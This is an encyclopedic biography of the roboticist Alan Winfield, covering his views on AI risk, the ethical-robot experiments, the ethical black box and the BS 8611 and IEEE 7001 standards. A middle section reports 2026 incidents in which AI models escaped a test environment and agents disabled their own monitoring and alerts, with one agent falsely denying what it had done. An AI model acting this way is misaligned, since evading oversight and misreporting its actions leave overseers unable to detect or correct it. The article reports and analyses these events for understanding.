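In February 2017 Jim al-Khalili interviewed Winfield on *The Life Scientific*, a BBC Radio 4 series about scientists' lives and work. BBC Radio 4 introduced him as the only professor of robot ethics in the world and said he thought robots would not take over, "at least not any time soon". At a British Academy debate that spring, he called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy" and said AI needed "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering". People trust airliners because the industry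 has strict regulation and open investigations of accidents, and he wanted the same for driverless cars.

In October he appeared on *HARDtalk*, a BBC interview programme. Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could end the human race, but Winfield said the bigger danger was "artificial stupidity". According to the BBC's *Prof Winfield* (2017), he called a robot takeover "an extraordinarily unlikely event" and said people should worry instead about jobs, AI weapons, and standards for driverless cars, care robots and medical diagnosis.

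He gave the House of Lords more detail that month. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) records him comparing AI systems to washing machines, which engineers must make safe and which cannot be responsible for anything. He saw a particular danger in chatbots and care robots, because people may come to believe that the machine cares about them. He also wanted ethics committees to approve AI research projects, as they do medical ones.

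Winfield's most demanding proposal was that AI should be transparent, meaning that it should always be possible to find out why an AI made a decision. He acknowledged that this would exclude deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, from uses where a mistake could do serious harm. When a peer asked whether AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, already failed this test, he agreed that it did but accepted that this mattered less in a game.

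### What he worried about in 2025

Winfield (2025) looked back at the *Observer* article in *AI and why we should all be worried*, a talk to the Swindon Science Cafe that June. He said the article came from a time when the singularity was the main worry. He asked whether AI itself posed an existential threat and answered "No", adding, "I fear human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence." This was a firmer denial than in 2014, when he had allowed that a catastrophe was possible. He mentioned the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants America and China to stop their companies from building artificial general intelligence and to develop safe AI tools instead, but did not set out the case for this.

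Most of the talk concerned problems that he had barely mentioned in 2017, including energy use. Winfield said that Sedol burned about 170 kilocalories in a two-hour match, which he equated to 1 watt, while AlphaGo drew a reported 50,000 watts. The 1-watt figure is wrong, because 170 kilocalories over two hours is nearly 100 watts. AlphaGo therefore used about 500 times as much power as Sedol, not 50,000 times. Winfield also cited a 2019 estimate that optimising the largest language model of the day emitted five times as much carbon as a car does over its lifetime, including its manufacture.

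His other main subject was labour. In 2017 he had worried about AI taking jobs. Now he said that AI was creating jobs instead, and that many of them were bad. People label images and speech to train AI systems, and moderators watch violent and abusive material for social media companies. Winfield said that moderators typically earned $28,800 a year, while the average salary at Facebook was over $250,000. He also said that some moderators developed symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress.

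These concerns predated the chatbot boom, as the talk was an extended version of one he had given in 2019. He had, however, become keener on regulation. In 2017 he told the Lords that standards were needed more than regulation, which he wanted mainly for systems that could cause serious harm. After a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February 2025, he welcomed a "strong consensus" for regulation and said he had lobbied for compulsory reporting of AI incidents. In March 2026 he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on a podcast, Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

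### The case for taking loss of control seriously

Researchers who fear losing control of AI would dispute the last two steps in Winfield's argument. An AI pursuing almost any goal would benefit from more resources and would need to stay switched on. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to seek resources and stop people from switching it off, even without malice or an accident. Intelligence by itself would not give it a better goal. If this is right, the fourth and fifth steps become likely once the third has happened, and multiplying their probabilities as though the steps were independent gives far too low a figure.

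Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom are the best-known proponents of this argument. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that it relies on using "intelligence" to mean both a broad, human-like ability and mere skill at reaching a fixed goal. A machine with the broad ability might reconsider its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defended the original argument as "very much alive and kicking". The problem with the objection is that a machine able to reconsider its goal may still keep it, especially if it judges any change by the goal it already has.

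Even a small chance of losing everything may be worth some effort to reduce, so the argument does not depend on catastrophe being likely. When the mathematician David Sumpter dismissed talk of an intelligence explosion as nonsense, Häggström (2013) replied in *No nonsense* that Sumpter was wrong to dismiss it, but did not try to show that such an explosion was probable.

Winfield's best response is that attention is limited and AI is already harming people. But one can prioritize present harms without ruling out the larger one, as does Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the British government. In *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, Shao (2026) reported that Shadbolt was not mainly focused on superintelligence but wanted researchers to keep studying AI systems that build more capable versions of themselves. Shadbolt also worried about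 systems that cheat or hack to achieve their assigned goals.

Some systems had already done so. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The models had still got out, even if Winfield could fairly blame human stupidity for the failure to respond in time.

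Two incidents that October bear more directly on the off switch. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent, while making a repair, turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of the staff chat history as a reason to silence them. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, disconnected it from a monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence with a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

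The two incidents weaken Winfield's assurance about control, though they do not refute his forecast, since neither was a catastrophe and OpenAI discovered both. The agents interfered with their own supervision without being superintelligent or redesigning themselves, so people can start to lose control even if the first three conditions in his argument are not met. People can pull the plug only if they know something is wrong, and one of the agents had disabled the alerts meant to warn them.

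The false denial also complicates his case for transparency. He told the Lords that an elderly person should be able to ask a care robot, "Why did you just do that?", and that accident investigators need access to what happened inside a machine. The OpenAI agent gave its user a false answer about what it had done, so an investigator would need a record that the machine could neither edit nor switch off.

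## Robot ethics: experiments, a flight recorder for robots and technical standards

Winfield had proposed such a recorder in 2017 with Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. By then his title had changed from Hewlett-Packard Professor of Electronic Engineering to Professor of Robot Ethics. He still used the engineering title in a Robohub biography that he wrote after becoming a media fellow in 2009, but he had the new one by February 2017, when he appeared on the BBC's *The Life Scientific*. That October the chairman of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence suggested that Winfield had written his own job description, and Winfield replied, "Something like that, yes."

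Winfield's interests had gradually shifted towards ethics before he became Professor of Robot Ethics. In Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, he said of the social effects of electronics, "When I was young I did not care." By about 2017 he was spending half his working hours on such questions.

Robot ethics, as in the Principles of Robotics, concerns people's conduct, while machine ethics is about giving robots ethical rules to follow. Winfield told a workshop at Cranfield University in June 2025 that robot ethics was much more pressing, because no ethical robots were yet in use outside laboratories. Until 2014 he had thought it impossible to build an ethical robot.

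### A robot that predicts consequences

Winfield changed his mind after thinking about a person who sees someone else about to walk into a hole. To prevent the accident, the onlooker has to predict it as well as want to stop it. Roboticists already had a tool for prediction, the simulator in which they test a program before running it on a real robot. Winfield proposed that the robot use a simulator continuously while it worked. He called this a consequence engine.

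Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, described how it works. Christian Blum, of the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed the robots and ran the experiments with help from Wenguo Liu, Winfield's collaborator on the foraging model. The engine repeats four steps:

1. It takes in the current positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. For each action open to the robot, it simulates what would happen to everyone over the next few seconds.
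3. It scores the danger to each of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. Once it has scored every action, it applies a rule and passes the permitted actions to the robot's ordinary controller.

In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
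| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right to block the person's path, although it could have stayed safe by standing still. Winfield wrote for Robohub that the engine only determines "what not to do", but ruling out every action except one has the same effect as commanding the robot to take it.

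The rule ignores the robot's own safety whenever its choice of action affects the person's danger. If one action would destroy the robot and leave the person's danger at 3, while another would leave the robot unharmed and the person's danger at 4, the robot would destroy itself. At Cranfield, Winfield explained the choice in the table differently, as the lowest combined score. That method also favours going ahead right, with a total of 8, but it would save the robot in the example above. Even with a rule this short, engineers have to decide how much risk to a person they would accept to save a robot.

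Winfield and his colleagues noticed that their rule resembled Asimov's first law, including its clause against letting people come to harm through inaction. They did not expect an ethicist to accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield quoted the more generous opinion that it could attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. He told the World Economic Forum that the robot behaved ethically only because somebody had programmed it to. According to Hutt (2016), in *How to build an ethical robot*, Winfield called such a machine an "ethical zombie".

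### One person near the hole, then two

In the experiment, an e-puck called A, after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and another called H stood in for the person. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A camera system tracked both robots and sent their positions to A. H could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

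The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck could carry, so it ran on a laptop connected to A by Wi-Fi. It ran about 600 times faster than real time. A had to make a new decision every half second, and in that time the simulator could run 300 seconds of events, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of thirty actions. Each action was a drive to a different point on a grid. A's programmed attraction to its destination set the actions' basic scores, and a stronger attraction to H took over when the engine predicted that H would fall. Winfield and colleagues wrote that this second attraction was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The engine therefore worked out when H was in danger, but the programmers had largely specified how A should respond. They also built the map of the arena into the simulator, so A could not have coped with a hole that moved.

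On its own, A went round the hole every time. When H was present, A left its route and drove close enough to set off H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away from the hole. A then continued to its destination. This worked every time, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) recalled that the team wanted more to report than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A rescued one of the two robots 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

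A usually had enough time to save either H or H2. But its controller kept no memory of earlier decisions, and the engine started afresh every half second, so A would set off towards H, turn towards H2 when the next predictions favoured it, and arrive too late for either. Winfield called this dithering, and later admitted to using "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence" in his description. Many of the successes were due to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one earlier, which gave A a head start before the other became a distraction.

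Winfield had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2. He thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one, and he wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. But a robot can stick to a decision without a theory of whose life matters more. One reader of the blog quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and doesn't reconsider. If A had done this, it would probably have saved at least one robot in most of the 14 failed runs. Those runs are therefore better evidence that A's program lacked a rule for sticking to its choice than that machines can't handle moral dilemmas.

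### The dark side

Dieter Vanderelst, a research fellow at UWE in 2015 and 2016, built a later version with two NAO robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an experiment based on the shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one carrying a reward and the other a penalty. One robot played the human and the other its assistant, and only the assistant had information on which button was which.

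About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions: going to the left or right button, pointing to either one, or doing nothing. It scored each predicted result by how far from the wrong button the player would end up. With *d* as that distance in metres, the score was

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A player standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one a metre away scored almost 1. The program calculated a similar score for the assistant's own position, and one line of code then determined which score counted.

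| Version | What the assistant maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Pointed to the right button if the player was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the player did |
| Aggressive | The player's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the player was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst had programmed the player to follow the assistant's advice, so the experiment does not measure how easily a robot could mislead a real person. It is also unsurprising that reversing a score reverses the behaviour. The more general argument is that, to help people, a robot must predict what they will do and have information about what they want, which it can also use to cheat them. Spreading the ethical rules through several independent checks would mean that reversing the behaviour took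 more than editing one line, but the robot would still have the dangerous information.

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse and that governments would have to legislate. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed their risks, but "Now I'm not so sure." A dishonest manufacturer might exploit customers, or a user might choose bad settings. He was most afraid of hackers turning a fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Any car with a computer is open to attack, but he thought a car whose behaviour depended on a few explicit rules would be much easier to weaponise. Encrypting the rules would not stop a hacker who had stolen the encryption keys.

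He continued the research, working with Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool and others from 2014 to 2018 on Verifiable Autonomy, a project that applied mathematical proof to robots with ethical rules. A proof can establish that a robot will follow its rules, but it doesn't protect against an attacker replacing them. In 2025 he titled his account of the Cranfield talk "How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't".

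### The ethical black box

If nobody can guarantee that a robot will behave well, people need to be able to find out afterwards what went wrong. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than a thousand measurements. Winfield and Jirotka argued in 2017 that every robot should have an equivalent. They named it the ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

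In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores the date and time, what the robot's sensors detected, the commands sent to its motors, what the motors actually did, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot works.

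Suppose a care robot drives into a patient. An investigator would start with the sensor readings from the seconds before the collision. If they show no obstacle, the sensors may have failed. If they show an obstacle and the recorded decision was to continue, the fault is probably in the software. If the decision was to stop and the motors received the command but kept turning, the investigator should look at the motors or brakes. Without the record, all three accidents might look the same to a witness.

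The 2022 text was a first draft for comment, and it leaves large gaps. Apart from items such as the time and a checksum, every field in the operational records is optional, including the sensor readings and the decisions, so a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that was useless to an investigator. The checksum detects accidental damage but is not designed to resist deliberate tampering. The one-way connection does not guarantee accurate data, since the robot's own controller supplies it. If the controller reported a false reason, as the OpenAI agent did to its user, the recorder would store it. An investigator could still check the reason against the sensor and motor records, if the manufacturer had chosen to keep them.

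EPSRC funded further work through RoboTIPS, a fellowship held by Jirotka from March 2019 to February 2024, with Winfield as co-investigator. The team planned to stage accidents with robots and hold mock investigations, in which witnesses would give evidence and a board would publish findings and recommendations. They did not expect the recorder to fully explain an accident by itself, and compared the process to an air accident inquiry. Winfield and his Oxford colleague Pericle Salvini presented the project's work on accident investigation in Paris in February 2025.

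An obvious objection is privacy. A robot in someone's home may see and hear almost everything that happens there, and the draft standard includes fields for camera images and sound. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, suggested that a robot toy store only the most recent few hours of data, and keep it inside the toy. This would limit what a thief or a curious company could obtain, and it would be enough to investigate a fall or a burn. It would not be enough to investigate how a child became obsessively attached to the toy over several months, another harm Winfield and Winkle wanted to prevent. The draft standard sets no limit in hours, and its example recorder holds two months of data. A longer record makes slow psychological harm easier to investigate but puts more of a family's life at risk of exposure.

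### Standards for designers

Accident investigation can't protect the first person harmed, so Winfield also worked on standards for the design stage. The Principles of Robotics led the British Standards Institution (BSI) to set up a working group on robot ethics, which he joined in 2012. The group's guide, BS 8611, came out in April 2016 and was probably the world's first published standard on the ethics of robots. BSI issued a revised edition in 2023.

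BS 8611 extends ordinary risk assessment beyond physical injury. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a possible source of such harm. The 2016 edition describes twenty hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of employment, and suggests ways to reduce each one. The standard is guidance, so products do not pass or fail it.

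Winfield and Winkle demonstrated the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear with a camera, an internet connection and a chatbot. One function let parents watch, listen and speak through the bear. A child might tell it a secret without realising that a parent was listening, and parents might come to rely on it in place of proper supervision. Winfield and Winkle rated both risks high. Having parents speak in their own voices would reduce the first, but they judged the second serious enough to remove the function. They admitted that such judgements are subjective, since there is no agreed measure of excessive trust. They also found hazards missing from the 2016 standard, such as weak security and toys that nobody can repair.

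Transparency became the subject of a separate standard, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield led the proposal for it and chaired the working group that wrote it. Since a user needs a different explanation from an accident investigator, the standard grades a system separately for each kind of person, from level 0, meaning no transparency, up to level 5. For the user of a care robot, the levels work roughly like this:

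- **Level 1:** a manual explains how the robot works and what it will do in typical situations.
- **Level 2:** interactive training lets the user rehearse with it.
- **Level 3:** the user can ask why the robot has just done something.
- **Level 4:** the user can ask what it would do in a given situation, such as a fall.
- **Level 5:** the robot explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user.

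A robot would reach level 3 if it came with a manual and training and could explain why it had just stopped in a doorway, but could not say what it would do if its owner fell. It might still score badly for investigators if it kept no records. The needs of users and investigators can also conflict. In a footnote to the black box draft, Winfield and colleagues observed that a robot answering such questions from its recorder would have to read the data back, which breaks the one-way rule.

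Manufacturers are free to ignore both standards. The best evidence of influence comes from UWE Bristol's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, which presents Winfield's work in a good light because the university submitted it to a national assessment of research. UNI Global Union, a federation representing over 20 million workers, made an "ethical black box" the second of its ten principles for AI. Sastra Robotics cited the wider IEEE ethics initiative in its rules. Both examples date from before IEEE 7001 was finished, and neither involves testing a product against it. In March 2026, when Winfield discussed his recent work on standards on the Robohub podcast, it was still unclear how many manufacturers used IEEE 7001.

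### Adviser and professor

Winfield had been advising governments since at least October 2013, when the Foreign Office invited him to brief a G8 committee on the risks of robotics and AI. In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, his written evidence to a House of Commons inquiry in May 2016, he explained that engineers kept AI out of safety-critical software because the usual checks assume that a system's behaviour will stay the same, and so are no longer valid as soon as it learns something new. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) cited him on the need to investigate how an AI reaches its decisions. MPs discussed the idea of a logging mechanism in a debate in January 2018.

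He also served on the ethics advisory board of the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, from 2015 to 2018, and co-wrote two sections of the Topol Review, a 2019 report on preparing NHS staff for digital technology. He co-chaired the committee that drafted general principles for the IEEE's ethics initiative, and the IEEE gave him a Special Recognition Award in 2021. He chairs the advisory board of Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute. His entry in UWE's research repository mentions work on a British standard for sustainable robotics. It also lists a DSc, a higher doctorate usually awarded for a substantial body of published research, but not when or where he received it.

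Sources differ on whether Winfield has formally retired. Some biographies call him Professor Emeritus, but his UWE Bristol staff profile, still online in August 2026, calls him Professor of Robot Ethics, as did Robohub that March. The staff profile is weak evidence of his current post because it still lists him as chair of the IEEE working group that completed its standard in 2021. In the later version of his I'm a Scientist profile, he described himself as a "Semi-retired professor".
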